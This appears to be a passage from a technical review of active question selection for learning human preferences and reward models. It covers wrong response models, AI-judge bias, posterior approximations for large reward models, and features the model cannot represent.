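Studies of perception provide better evidence that reliability can rise as a difference grows and then fall again. People judge depth from the disparity between the images in their two eyes, and they fail when the disparity is too small or too large. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, note that researchers often discard data with this shape. In one study of pitch perception in people with cochlear implants, researchers threw out 15% of the data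 for that reason.

### Errors that come back

When people repeat their errors, asking the same question again can make the robot's estimate worse. One answer with 75% reliability provides 0.189 bits of information. If the robot asks the same question five times and the person repeats the first answer each time, the robot computes odds of 243 to 1 when the true odds are 3 to 1. Its score then falls by 0.99 bits on average.

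Systematic bias is more common than the mixed-up buttons in Golovin and colleagues' counterexample, which are an extreme case. Du and colleagues explain how active selection can make this bias appear in the training data even when the judge looks well calibrated. For each pair, let δ be the judge's probability of choosing the first reply minus the human probability, and let X be the difference between the replies on some feature. The average of δ × X over the training pairs distorts the learned weight on that feature.

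Suppose a judge is ten percentage points too likely to choose the longer reply (δ = 0.1), and the longer reply is always listed first. Let X be +1 if the longer reply is the friendlier one and −1 otherwise. In the full pool, the longer reply is friendlier half the time, so the average of δ × X is zero and the bias doesn't affect the weight on friendliness. If active selection happens to favour pairs in which the longer reply is friendlier, so that they make up 80% of the queries, the average becomes 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06. The system then learns a positive weight on friendliness that comes entirely from the judge's bias toward length.

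### Adaptive questions in marketing surveys

Market researchers ran into a related problem with *conjoint* surveys, in which people compare descriptions of products and the analyst estimates how much each feature is worth to them (its *partworth*). Adaptive conjoint analysis, one of the most popular versions, uses a person's earlier answers to pick two products that seem as close in value to that person as possible, a rule called *utility balance*. The person then rates how strongly they prefer one of them. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, showed that utility balance biases the estimated partworths.

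In a simplified version of the argument, a handle and a logo are each worth 10 points to the buyers of a laptop bag. The first question compares a bag that has only the handle with one that has only the logo. The correct rating is zero, but half the respondents err by two points in favor of the handle and half by two points in favor of the logo. When the handle seems to be worth more, the next question is about the logo by itself, because the feature that seems less valuable makes for a more even comparison. Those answers average 10, so the logo comes out at 10 and the handle at 12. For the other half of the respondents, the handle comes out at 10 and the logo at 12. Averaged over everyone, each feature seems to be worth 11 points.

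Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 respondents and ten features worth between 10 and 100 points. Twenty adaptive questions inflated the estimate of the smallest partworth by 18% and the largest by 12%. Because the distortion was uneven, it also shifted the estimates of what people would pay. The most valuable feature was worth $150 to buyers but was estimated at $142, so a firm that could add it for $145 would wrongly leave it out. When they kept the same questions but drew fresh errors for the answers, the bias disappeared, which confirms that it came from choosing questions based on earlier errors.

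In the simulations, the balanced questions were also 26.5% less efficient than a fixed set of questions. When every pair is nearly a tie, the ratings give little information about the overall size of the partworths. In a real survey about laptop bags, with 80 people answering adaptive questions and 88 answering fixed ones, errors were 16% larger on the adaptive questions, although some researchers had hoped that hard choices would make people think harder and err less.

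This evidence applies only partly to EIG, because the rule was utility balance and the answers were ratings. When Hauser and Toubia simulated an adaptive method that asked for plain choices, they found no significant bias of this kind, and efficiency was 3% higher than with fixed questions. Their result on errors still matters for any selection criterion that tends to favour questions where the options are nearly tied.

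*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* replies that a Bayesian analyst can ignore how the survey chose its questions. For two questions, the probability of everything that happened is

P(answer 1 | w) × P(question 2 | answer 1) × P(answer 2 | question 2, w)

The middle factor doesn't contain w, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. This works only if the analysis includes every answer that influenced the choice of questions and P(answer | w) is correct. I think the second condition limits the reply severely. With a wrong response model, the middle factor still cancels, but the posterior settles on the w that best fits the answers to whichever questions were asked. This happened to the robot that only asked about x = 1, even though it applied Bayes' rule correctly.

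### When learning about noise crowds out learning about preferences

Perception researchers often use EIG to find a *threshold*, the signal strength at which a person answers correctly at some set rate, usually 75%. Chopin and colleagues simulated six ways of choosing the signals, with 60 to 120 trials per person. When the assumed response curve had the right shape, the adaptive methods were far more accurate than a fixed list of signals. But when people's performance rose and then fell while the assumed curve only rose, the median bias was above 4,000%.

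The fixed list of questions failed just as badly, which suggests that asking random questions is not enough protection against a wrong model. Most of the failure came from interpreting the answers with the wrong response curve.

Allowing the curve to fall again brought the median bias below 5% for every method. With the two best methods, this extra flexibility did little harm for people whose performance never fell. With 60 trials, the methods failed to flag about 4% of people who answered entirely at random, up from 0. With 120 trials, the extra flexibility had practically no downside.

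The psychologist Nick Prins describes problems with both fixing a noise setting, such as the lapse rate, and adding it to the list of things to learn. If the experimenter fixes the lapse rate at the wrong value, estimates of the threshold are biased, especially with adaptive methods. If the method also tries to learn the lapse rate, it wastes many trials on a *nuisance parameter*, a quantity the experimenter isn't interested in for its own sake.

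A household robot could make the same mistake. Suppose it gives even odds to its owner being brisk or roomy, and even odds to the owner being careful or guessing. It can ask about a close pair, which a careful owner gets right 80% of the time, or ask a check question with an obvious answer, which a careful owner gets right 99% of the time.

| Question | EIG about preferences and carefulness (bits) | EIG about preferences alone (bits) |
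|---|---|---|
| Close pair | 0.139 | 0.066 |
| Check question | 0.279 | 0 |

A robot that scores questions by what they reveal about every unknown, including the lapse rate, starts with the check question. Prins's solution, the *psi-marginal* method, keeps the lapse rate in the posterior but scores each question only by what it reveals about the quantities of interest, here the owner's preferences. It can still choose a question that measures the noise if the answer would help estimate those preferences. After the owner has answered about the close pair, the check question is expected to give 0.022 bits about preferences, because it indicates how far to trust that answer. Another close pair is expected to give 0.049 bits, so the robot keeps asking about preferences for now. In Chopin and colleagues' simulations, psi-marginal and a variant of it were the most accurate methods throughout.

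Du and colleagues apply the same principle to AI judges. They model the judge's choices as σ(X·θ + W·a), where θ holds the human reward weights and W·a describes how the judge deviates from people. A pair that looks informative about θ may mostly provide information about a. With one parameter of each kind and a correlation of ρ between their effects on the labels, accounting for a leaves only 1 − ρ² of the apparent information about θ, or 19% at ρ = 0.9. Their method chooses pairs by this remaining information, weighted by its effect on the resulting policy.

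This adjustment reduced average regret by 29.1% compared with the same design without it, on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on chatbot replies. The tests covered 17 judges and 15 labelling budgets. The method needs some trusted human labels and a good description of how judges deviate. If it has to learn that description from limited data, errors in the description can make it perform worse than the unadjusted design.

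### What robust methods give up

The simplest protection is to learn less from each answer. In the maximin approach of Abdulsamad and colleagues, an imaginary opponent may change the assumed probabilities within a fixed budget, and the experimenter picks the design with the best worst case. The solution multiplies the prior by the likelihood raised to a power α between 0 and 1:

new posterior ∝ prior × P(answer | w)^α

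At α = 1 this is ordinary Bayes. As α approaches 0 the system stops learning. Returning to the question with an assumed reliability of 95%, α = 0.5 makes the robot 81% sure after an answer instead of 95%. The table compares this with a robot that learns the noise, starting from even odds that its owner is careful or guessing:

| How the robot reads the answer | Gain if the owner is right 95% of the time | Gain if the owner guesses | Break-even reliability |
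|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the model | 0.714 | −1.198 | 78% |
| Raises the likelihood to the power 0.5 | 0.596 | −0.360 | 67% |
| Gives even odds to careful and guessing | 0.466 | −0.163 | 62% |

These gains are from a single answer. A robot that learns the noise level soon infers from an owner's consistent answers that the owner is careful, which removes most of the loss in the first column. A robot with a fixed α keeps discounting the answers for the whole session.

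To learn the noise scale β, the designer also has to fix the length of w, for instance at one, because the choices depend only on the product of β and w.

At α = 0.5, the maximin approach also lowers the score of the 95% question from 0.714 bits to 0.478, and that of an 85% question from 0.390 to 0.222. The order stays the same, so in the pool of ten the robot would still pick the question on which its owner guesses, though it would lose less by doing so. The order does change when some questions' gains vary more than others', because the approach penalizes questions that rely on a rare, very revealing answer.

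Abdulsamad and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated experiments on each of two problems, neither involving preferences. The first was an A/B test, which compares success rates in two groups, with more variation than the model allowed for. Ordinary EIG designs gave an error of 0.106, barely below the 0.109 from random designs. With α = 0.115, the errors were 0.071 for chosen designs and 0.090 for random ones. The second problem was a straight-line fit with more outliers than the model allowed for. Robustness reduced the error of chosen designs only from 0.257 to 0.247 at best, but it reduced the error of random designs from 0.682 to 0.462. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the cautious update rather than from better questions. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case designs can be too conservative, and how to set α as answers come in remains unsolved.

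Barlas and colleagues replace the likelihood with exp(−ω × loss), where the designer chooses the loss and the learning rate ω, and use it both to score questions and to update beliefs. They call the score the *Gibbs expected information gain*. Some losses give less weight to surprising data. One of their four tests involved preferences, with a simulated agent choosing between two baskets of goods ten times. The losses designed for outliers don't work with that response model, so Barlas and colleagues used the ordinary likelihood raised to the power 0.6, and errors were low whether or not the model was right.

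A test with drug concentrations was less reassuring. The method learned too slowly to keep up with ordinary EIG when the model was right. With a wrong model, the version that raised the likelihood to the power 0.2 got worse as data accumulated.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, change which questions the system asks. They split a prediction's error into the error that even the best version of the model would make and the gap between that version and the one learned so far. These can cancel. If the best version's prediction is 0.2 too high, the squared error is 0.09 when the learned version predicts 0.1 higher still, but only 0.01 when it predicts 0.1 lower. Their score multiplies EIG by one factor that favours questions resembling the cases the system will face in use and another that favours questions where the errors are likely to cancel.

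In all three of their tests with wrong models, choosing questions by this score beat both EIG and random choice. Computing the score requires knowing what the cases in use will look like, and its settings need tuning by hand. It can also fail with other kinds of wrong model, as it did in Barlas and colleagues' drug test, where it performed so badly that they left it off the graph.

Systems used only to make a final decision may need less protection against a wrong model of human answers. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) chooses queries to limit the worst-case regret of its recommendation. Its results on real data got only slightly worse when the assumed noise level was wrong.

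### Checking the model with random questions

Maximising EIG yields data that are poor for detecting a wrong response model. The system first asks the questions it predicts to be 50–50, and someone who guesses will answer them 50–50, as predicted. To detect guessing, the system needs questions whose answers it predicts confidently, and a random sample of pairs will contain some.

Suppose the system sets aside 20 such pairs, each with a predicted answer that should be right 95% of the time. On average, one answer should differ from the prediction. Four or more would differ less than 2% of the time if the 95% figure were correct, but 77% of the time if the person were actually 75% reliable. If a tenth of all questions are random and each yields half as much information as a chosen one, the system loses only 5% of its information when the model is right. Repeating a few questions later in the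 session would also expose guessing. Neither check reveals a bias that the system has already learned to predict, such as a judge's preference for long replies. Detecting such a bias requires labels from people the developers trust.

I would start by learning the noise scale and allowing for lapses, because both do little harm if they turn out unnecessary. I would also add random checks to any long session. Discounting every answer makes more sense for short sessions, which end before the system can learn how noisy the person is.

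The evidence that EIG fails badly when the response model is wrong comes almost entirely from simulations, in which the researchers chose how wrong the model would be. Developers could measure how wrong it is for real people. They would ask each person a mix of EIG-chosen and random questions, hold back some of the random answers, and compute how much information each remaining question was expected to give about the held-back answers. They would then compare this with how much each answer actually improved predictions of the held-back answers. If every question fell short by about the same proportion, the assumed noise level would probably be wrong, and learning β should fix most of the shortfall. If the shortfall were concentrated in the highest-scoring questions, EIG would be selecting questions where the model was wrong, and developers would have good reason to use random pairs until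 they had a better response model.

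## Whether the uncertainty of large reward models can be measured well enough

Even when the response model is right, expected information gain (EIG) depends on an accurate posterior over the reward model's weights. The household robot had only two weights, and a program could draw plausible values for both in seconds. A reward model built on a language model can have nine billion weights. A bell-curve posterior over that many requires a table of how each weight varies with every other, with about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries. Developers therefore use rough approximations, and the evidence is mixed on whether these are good enough for choosing questions.

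### Four substitutes for the posterior

The oldest substitute is the ensemble. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) started every member as a copy of the same pretrained language model, gave it a new final layer with random weights, and trained the whole network on human comparisons. To make the members differ more, they trained each one on only a random half of the comparisons and gave those double weight.

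The members of an ensemble inherit the same pretraining, so they can share the same mistakes. Suppose five members give reply A a chance of between 88% and 92% of beating reply B, but people split evenly between the two. The computed expected information gain is 0.0016 bits, so the system won't ask the question that would correct all five.

Training several complete networks also takes a lot of computation. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) kept the language model unchanged, or *frozen*, and trained an ensemble of small networks, called *heads*, on its features. The language model has to process each reply only once, so a single graphics processor was enough even with a base model of 140 billion parameters. But the ensemble can capture only uncertainty about how to use the features. If the frozen model gives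 two replies the same features, each head gives both the same reward and the EIG is zero, however strongly people prefer one of them. The household robot had this problem with the two routes around the sofa.

An *epistemic neural network* makes several predictions that differ from the start. In the version that Asghari and colleagues used, a main head gives the best estimate of the reward, and each of 100 extra heads adds two numbers to it. One comes from a *prior network*, whose random weights never change, and the other from a network that learns from the answers. Suppose one prior network adds 0.8 to reply A's lead over reply B and another subtracts 0.8. After enough answers about similar pairs, the learning networks cancel these contributions and the heads agree. For an unfamiliar pair that the main head scores equally, these contributions remain, so the two heads give A a 69% and a 31%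 chance of being preferred, and the EIG is 0.11 bits.

The designer chooses the size of the prior networks' contributions. Doubling it would give the same pair a score of 0.35 bits, with no new information about the person. The extra heads add well under 5% more parameters, but they represent uncertainty only about the last step of the calculation. Asghari and colleagues list uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

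Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a proper posterior, but only over a small number of combinations of weights. Their method, PreferenceEKF, works like this:

1. Train the network briefly on a few answered questions, and save its weights at 200 points along the way.
2. Find the 200 main directions in which the weights moved.
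3. Describe the network by its position along those directions, with a bell curve for the uncertainty.
4. After each answer, shift and narrow the bell curve with an *extended Kalman filter*, a standard method in robotics for tracking something through noisy measurements.
5. To score questions, draw positions from the bell curve and turn each one back into a full set of weights.

Tracking uncertainty only along chosen directions shrinks the table of covariances for a small network with 5,377 weights from 29 million entries to 40,000. The filter leaves out uncertainty in other directions, and its single bell curve can't represent two separate possibilities, such as an owner who is either brisk or roomy but nothing in between.

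The filter also assumes that the noise in every answer has a variance of 0.07. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the answer to a predicted tie has a variance of 0.25. If the reward difference in such a pair has a variance of 1, one answer should reduce it to about 0.80, but the filter reduces it to 0.53. The system therefore underestimates its uncertainty after near-ties, which EIG selects more often as learning proceeds.

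### From robots to summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a system on simulated robot movements and Atari games. They used an ensemble of networks to choose comparisons, selecting the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. According to Gleave and Irving, this made learning more efficient in about three quarters of the tasks, but the benefit varied greatly between tasks.

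Disagreement is not quite the same as EIG. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, who take their rule from Christiano and colleagues, count votes. If a fraction p of the networks prefer A, the pair scores p(1 − p). Two sets of predictions from five networks show what vote counting leaves out:

| Predicted chances of A | Vote score | EIG in bits |
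|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.0003 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.99 | 0 | 0.11 |

The top row gets the highest vote score possible with five networks, even though all five predict almost the same thing. Ensembles with vote counting nevertheless did best in Shin and colleagues' control tasks, ahead of information gain and dropout. On similar tasks, however, Zhou and Biyik tried three selection criteria with five kinds of posterior, and only information gain roughly matched or beat random selection with all five.

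Control benchmarks may be a poor way to test whether the uncertainty of large reward models can be measured well enough. Shin and colleagues found that on many of these benchmarks, a robot trained with every reward set to zero performed about as well as one trained with the true rewards. In Zhou and Biyik's tests, reward models that differed clearly in how well they predicted preferences led to similarly good behaviour.

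Gleave and Irving tested ensembles of reward models on language, using real human choices between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. For each query, they drew 16 pairs at random from a pool of about 93,000 and kept the one with the highest score. They compared three scores, including the variance of the members' predictions, with random selection. After 4,096 labels, none did significantly better than random. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so when it gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred that summary about 70% of the time. This means the ensemble could predict its overall error rate, but it doesn't show that the ensemble could identify which errors more labels would fix.

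To check this, they trained an *oracle* reward model on the full dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from the oracle and, for each pair, compared the variance of the members' predictions with the ensemble's error relative to the oracle. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if pairs with higher variance always had larger errors, was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Inconsistent annotators can't explain the low correlations, because the oracle supplied the labels.

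Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model. They say that staying close to that model reduces the number of labels needed but leaves little variety among the members. Christiano and colleagues did not have this problem because, like most earlier researchers working on ensembles, they trained their networks from scratch. Shin and colleagues found that different random starting weights produced enough variety in that case. Extrapolating from their own results, Gleave and Irving guess that thousands of members might be enough.

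A score with a correlation of 0.36 can still help find pairs with large errors. If the scores and the errors followed bell curves, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates would have an error 0.64 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.77 if the score were perfect. Selection should then have helped a little, if labels are most useful on pairs with large errors.

### Too many questions about the same prompt

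Melo and colleagues attribute part of the failure to redundancy in batches made up of the highest-scoring pairs. If the heads disagree about what makes a good summary of one post, they probably disagree about several pairs of summaries of that post, so all of those pairs get high scores. Their pool held about 92,000 pairs for only 14,000 prompts. When BALD chose a batch of 320 pairs, only about 70% of the prompts were distinct.

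Their method, BAL-PM, adds a reward for variety:

score = BALD score + 0.01 × [ln D − ψ(n + 1)]

The language model turns every prompt into a point in its feature space. D is twice the distance from the prompt to its 13th-nearest neighbour in the whole pool, so it is larger for more isolated prompts. The count n is the number of prompts within that distance that the system has already chosen, including those in the current batch. The function ψ, the *digamma function*, grows roughly like a logarithm. The first choice in a neighbourhood lowers its neighbours' scores by 0.01 points, the second by a further 0.005, and the third by another 0.0033.

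Suppose three pairs for one prompt have BALD scores of 0.050, 0.049 and 0.048, and a pair for an equally isolated prompt elsewhere scores 0.045. BALD ranks the three pairs for the same prompt highest. BAL-PM picks the pair at 0.050, then lowers its scores for the other two by 0.01, so it picks the pair at 0.045 next. The BALD scores stay fixed until the whole batch has been labelled, and only the counts change, so this takes far less computation than scoring a batch jointly.

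With real human labels on the Reddit summaries, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict held-out choices equally well. The saving was 68% when the test used people's choices between summaries of news articles, though all the training labels came from Reddit. BALD alone did no better than random selection on the Reddit test but somewhat better on the news test. Even with larger base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BALD saved no labels on Reddit, while BAL-PM saved between 31% and 33%.

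Both variety and the BALD term contribute to the gain. When Melo and colleagues removed the BALD term and chose questions only for variety, the method did worse. It did much worse when they replaced the BALD term with total uncertainty, which includes answer noise. This is the best evidence so far that heads on a frozen model contain usable information about what it would learn from real people's answers. The heads' uncertainty was too crude to choose a batch by itself, but it improved a batch that was already varied.

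Redundancy probably explains less of Gleave and Irving's result. They drew 16 new candidate pairs at random for every query, and a draw that small from so many prompts rarely includes two pairs for the same prompt. Differences in the two teams' posteriors, or in how they measured success, may matter more.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the variety term favours isolated prompts, which may be isolated because they are nonsense. A prompt ten times as far from its neighbours as usual gains 0.023 points, more than it would lose from two earlier choices nearby. If nonsensical prompts were scattered across the feature space, choosing one would barely lower the score of the next, and annotators would keep getting them. If the language model grouped them together, the count n would soon rise and the problem would fade. The Reddit posts were ordinary text, so the experiments didn't test this.

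### Gains with a simulated annotator

Asghari and colleagues avoided repeated prompts differently, by using each of their 200,000 training prompts only once. For each prompt, the system chose from 120 possible pairs of new replies and asked about the pair whose predicted answer varied most across the 100 heads. It updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 answers.

The annotator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Asghari and colleagues chose a much larger model so that its preferences would be too complicated for the 9-billion-parameter model to represent exactly. With the same continual updating, chosen pairs led to a higher win rate than random ones. The random-pair version had a simpler reward head, but they report that a more complex head didn't improve the random-pair methods, so better questions probably explain the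 higher win rate.

Besides the tenfold saving in labels that they measured against a conventional method, they project that a million labels would do the work of a billion, a thousandfold saving. To get this figure, they fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

to the results for each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants, and extended both curves well beyond the data. The projection for the conventional method extends the curve from 200,000 labels to a billion. The thousandfold figure therefore depends on both curves keeping their shape.

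### A better posterior without better questions

Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other substitutes for the posterior on 12 simulated control tasks. Each method began with eight answered questions and chose 60 more from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A program that knew the true rewards gave the answers and picked the worse option in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. Their measure of success was how well the reward model predicted held-out choices, averaged over the whole session. With EIG as the selection criterion, choosing questions changed that measure by these amounts compared with random selection:

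| Substitute for the posterior | Change from choosing questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around the best fit) | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random draws of the last layer only | +0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

PreferenceEKF with chosen questions beat the ensemble with chosen questions by 0.05. Choosing questions had improved PreferenceEKF by only 0.01, so even with random questions it was about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen ones. Most of its advantage therefore came from learning more from each answer rather than from asking better questions. A PreferenceEKF run took about 12 minutes, compared with 13 hours for random draws of the last layer, which predicted about equally well.

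Zhou and Biyik then replaced the program's answers with choices from crowd workers. None of the five methods predicted these choices well, and none did better with selected questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers wanted different things, which a bell curve around one reward function can't capture. The household robot example shows how this could make EIG fail. Suppose the robot asks about the pair for which brisk owners answer "A" 90% of the time and roomy owners 10% of the time, and a brisk person and a roomy person give opposite answers. The robot is back at even odds between brisk and roomy, and the same question again scores 0.531 bits. The robot treats disagreement between people as uncertainty about one person, so it keeps asking about it.

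The networks in the main experiments had two hidden layers of 64 units. For images, Zhou and Biyik used a larger pretrained network but applied the filter only to its small final part. They say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of large language models.

### When BALD collapsed

*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) reports a much worse failure. The task was to label the emotion in Reddit comments, with 28 possible labels and three to five annotators per comment. Inoshita and Ueno drew 30 versions of a single final layer on top of a frozen language model, and added 500 labels in each of 20 rounds. Final accuracy was about 45% in the three runs with random selection, but 30%, 20% and 8% in the three runs with BALD. Choosing the comments with the most uncertain label did as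 well as random selection.

They blame the batches' lack of variety, which they think led BALD to concentrate on rare emotions. In a two-way comparison, swapping the options swaps the answer, so neither answer is rare and preference learning shouldn't fail in exactly this way. It can still concentrate on rare kinds of prompt.

The posterior, using the same 30 versions of the final layer, was still better than an ensemble or dropout at detecting wrong predictions. A developer who had tested it only on that task would have had no warning of the collapse.

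### What could explain the opposite results

The language and control experiments differ in almost every part of their design:

| Experiment | How the system chose | Who gave the labels | Result compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Best of 16 pairs from a fixed pool | People | No significant gain |
| Melo and colleagues, BALD alone | 320 pairs at a time from a fixed pool | People | No gain on Reddit, some on news |
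| Melo and colleagues, BAL-PM | The same, with a reward for variety | People | 33% and 68% fewer labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | Best of 120 new pairs per prompt, 64 prompts at a time | A reward model | Higher win rate |
| Zhou and Biyik, main test | One pair at a time from a fixed pool | A program | Significant gain with three of the five posteriors, but not with PreferenceEKF or dropout |
| Zhou and Biyik, crowd labels | One pair at a time from a fixed pool | People | No gain |
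| Inoshita and Ueno | 500 comments at a time from a fixed pool | People | Much worse |

Batches without any protection against repetition did badly or gained little, which supports Melo and colleagues' explanation. But avoiding large batches isn't enough, since PreferenceEKF updated its posterior after every answer and still gained almost nothing from choosing its questions.

Selection may look better with new replies partly because random pairs of new replies are worse. Two replies from one model often differ only in wording, as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." did, and even a rough measure of disagreement is enough to avoid such pairs. New replies also keep the questions close to what the model currently writes, whereas a fixed pool may run out of useful pairs.

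Simulated annotators are easier to learn from than people because they have a single set of preferences and their choices follow the formula that the system assumes. According to Melo and colleagues, human labellers typically agree with one another on only 60% to 75% of such comparisons. Such noisy answers carry little information, even when the question is well chosen. But the source of the labels doesn't alone determine whether choosing questions this way helps. BAL-PM produced savings with human labels, while PreferenceEKF and dropout showed no benefit with simulated labels in Zhou and Biyik's main test.

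The teams also measured different things. Gleave and Irving measured accuracy, which is how often the reward model picked the summary that people preferred. Melo and colleagues measured the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to people's choices. If the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.6 to 0.9, its logarithm improves from about −0.5 to −0.1, but accuracy stays the same. Some of BAL-PM's saving might therefore disappear if it were measured by accuracy. Asghari and colleagues measured the quality of the finished language model, which matters most in practice, but they judged it with the same reward model that had supplied the labels.

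### Testing whether the score predicts improvement

Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble's variance predicts its error on the same pair. A study of images suggests that passing this test wouldn't be enough to make the variance a good way to choose questions. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) used pictures that several people had labelled, so they could compute the model's true avoidable error on each one. They chose pictures for labelling by this error, which can't be known in practice. On seven sets of pictures, of subjects such as plankton and trees, this did about as well as random selection or worse. For guessing people's ages from photographs, it beat random selection by 2.8% or 7.5%, depending on which labels the model was trained on. In both cases, selecting by standard uncertainty scores generally worked better than selecting by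 the true error.

A label is useful when it improves the model's predictions on other inputs. A model may be badly wrong about one odd picture, and correcting it may improve no other prediction. Prediction-oriented scores such as EPIG address this problem. A reward model's uncertainty estimates could likewise match its errors perfectly and still lead to poor questions, which might be why the weak but real correlation between uncertainty and error in Gleave and Irving's work brought no benefit. A higher correlation would therefore not settle whether the posterior is good enough for choosing questions.

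A more direct test would use the existing human labels for the Reddit summaries. Researchers would train a reward model on a few thousand random labels and compute the joint EIG of, say, 200 different batches of 320 pairs. They would then add each batch separately to the starting data, retrain, and measure how much better the model predicted held-out human choices. Some batches should differ in EIG but have equally varied prompts, and others should have equal EIG but differ in how varied their prompts are. This would take little compute if only heads on a frozen model were trained. Melo and colleagues ran 75 rounds of training and selection in about a day on one graphics processor, so retraining three times on each of the 200 batches would take a little over a week.

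If batches with higher EIG improved the model more than equally varied batches with lower EIG, the posterior would be good enough to use. If only the variety of prompts mattered, developers could drop the ensemble and just choose varied prompts. Scoring the same batches with full ensembles, epistemic neural networks and subspace filters would show which substitute predicts improvement best.

Recorded labels can't show what happens with new replies, because nobody has compared them. Testing this would require paid annotators to label pairs of replies from the model in training, with the pairs chosen at random, for variety alone, by EIG alone, and by both together. Some annotators should see the same pair twice, on different days, and several people should label each of a sample of pairs. If people mostly contradicted themselves, a better noise setting might be enough. If they were consistent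 but disagreed with one another, the reward model would need to represent different people before its uncertainty could help much in choosing questions.

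## Whether the questions can reach what people value

Expected information gain (EIG) ranks questions by how well they distinguish between the reward functions that a system can represent. In the sampling formula that Zhou and Biyik use, every term comes from a reward model drawn from the posterior. If none of those models can express something the person cares about, it does not affect which question comes next, even when the response model is right and the posterior is accurate.

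### A rug that the robot doesn't measure

Suppose the household robot's owner puts a weight of 8 on speed and 2 on distance, but also takes six points off any trajectory that crosses their pale rug. The robot has no feature for the rug.

The robot asks about the usual pair, the faster trajectory A and the more distant B, and A crosses the rug. Under the robot's formula, a brisk owner gives A 9 points and B 6. But this owner dislikes wheel marks on the rug, so they give A only 3 points and choose B 95% of the time. After hearing "B", the robot is 95% sure that the owner is roomy, because it mistakes the dislike of wheel marks for a liking for distance.

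The question about the sofa would help here. Say the left-hand route crosses the rug and the right-hand one doesn't. The owner would choose the right-hand route 99.8% of the time. But the two routes match on speed and distance, so the question's EIG is zero. The table shows what changes if the robot gets a third feature, with even odds that the rug costs nothing or six points:

| | Two features | Rug added |
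|---|---|---|
| EIG of A or B (bits) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| EIG of left or right of the sofa (bits) | 0 | 0.30 |
| Probability of "brisk" after the owner picks B | 5% | 34% |

Without the third feature, whether more answers help depends on which trajectories cross the rug. If each trajectory has an even chance of crossing it, the owner picks the faster one about 74% of the time, and the robot gradually learns that the owner is brisk. If all the fast trajectories cross the rug, a second "B" makes the robot 99.8% sure of the wrong answer. EIG doesn't account for the rug, so the highest-scoring pairs could easily all run through the same room.

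*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* tested this kind of gap in simulation. For each setting, it created 50 artificial people with random weights on 3 to 15 features and asked each of them to make 5 to 50 comparisons. One version used BALD to choose the comparisons, a second picked the pair closest to the current boundary between "A" and "B", and a third picked pairs at random. Each version then predicted answers to 1,000 new comparisons. As the number of features missing from the system grew, all three methods became less accurate and the lead of the two active ones shrank. Something similar happened when people followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to anyone over 50, while the system fitted a weighted sum. In that case, with few features, active selection did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse.

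In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks about the missing feature directly. It learns from people who push its arm when they dislike what it is doing. If no known feature explains a push, the robot asks the person to guide the arm from places where the missing feature is strong to places where it is absent. For the rug, that would mean starting over the middle of it and moving off. On a real arm with seven joints, this took less data than inferring everything from demonstrations, and the learned reward generalised better. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) stresses that the person teaches the feature before the robot updates its reward function, which keeps the push from distorting the weights on the old features.

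A comparison gives less warning than a push that a feature is missing. The robot may be unable to explain a push's direction and force, but it can always dismiss a single "B" as a slip. One remedy is to ask ten questions like the one about the sofa, in which the options match on every known feature, and to repeat them a week later. If the owner were indifferent, the two sets of answers would agree on all ten questions about once in a thousand times. The designer has to add these questions by hand because their EIG is zero, and full agreement would show that a feature is missing but not which one.

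### The same question a week later

That check works only if the owner still wants the same thing after a week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people do. They showed people pairs of imaginary kidney patients, who differed in features such as years of life to be gained and time on the waiting list, and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. They held ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. In the larger of their two studies, six comparisons came up twice per session, with the patients' sides and the order of the features shuffled.

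The 52 people analysed almost never changed their minds about the three easy cases. On the three contested ones, they went against their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time, and only five people were consistent throughout. Haste probably doesn't explain this, because people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. These changes were also more common when a person's fitted rewards for the two patients were close, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

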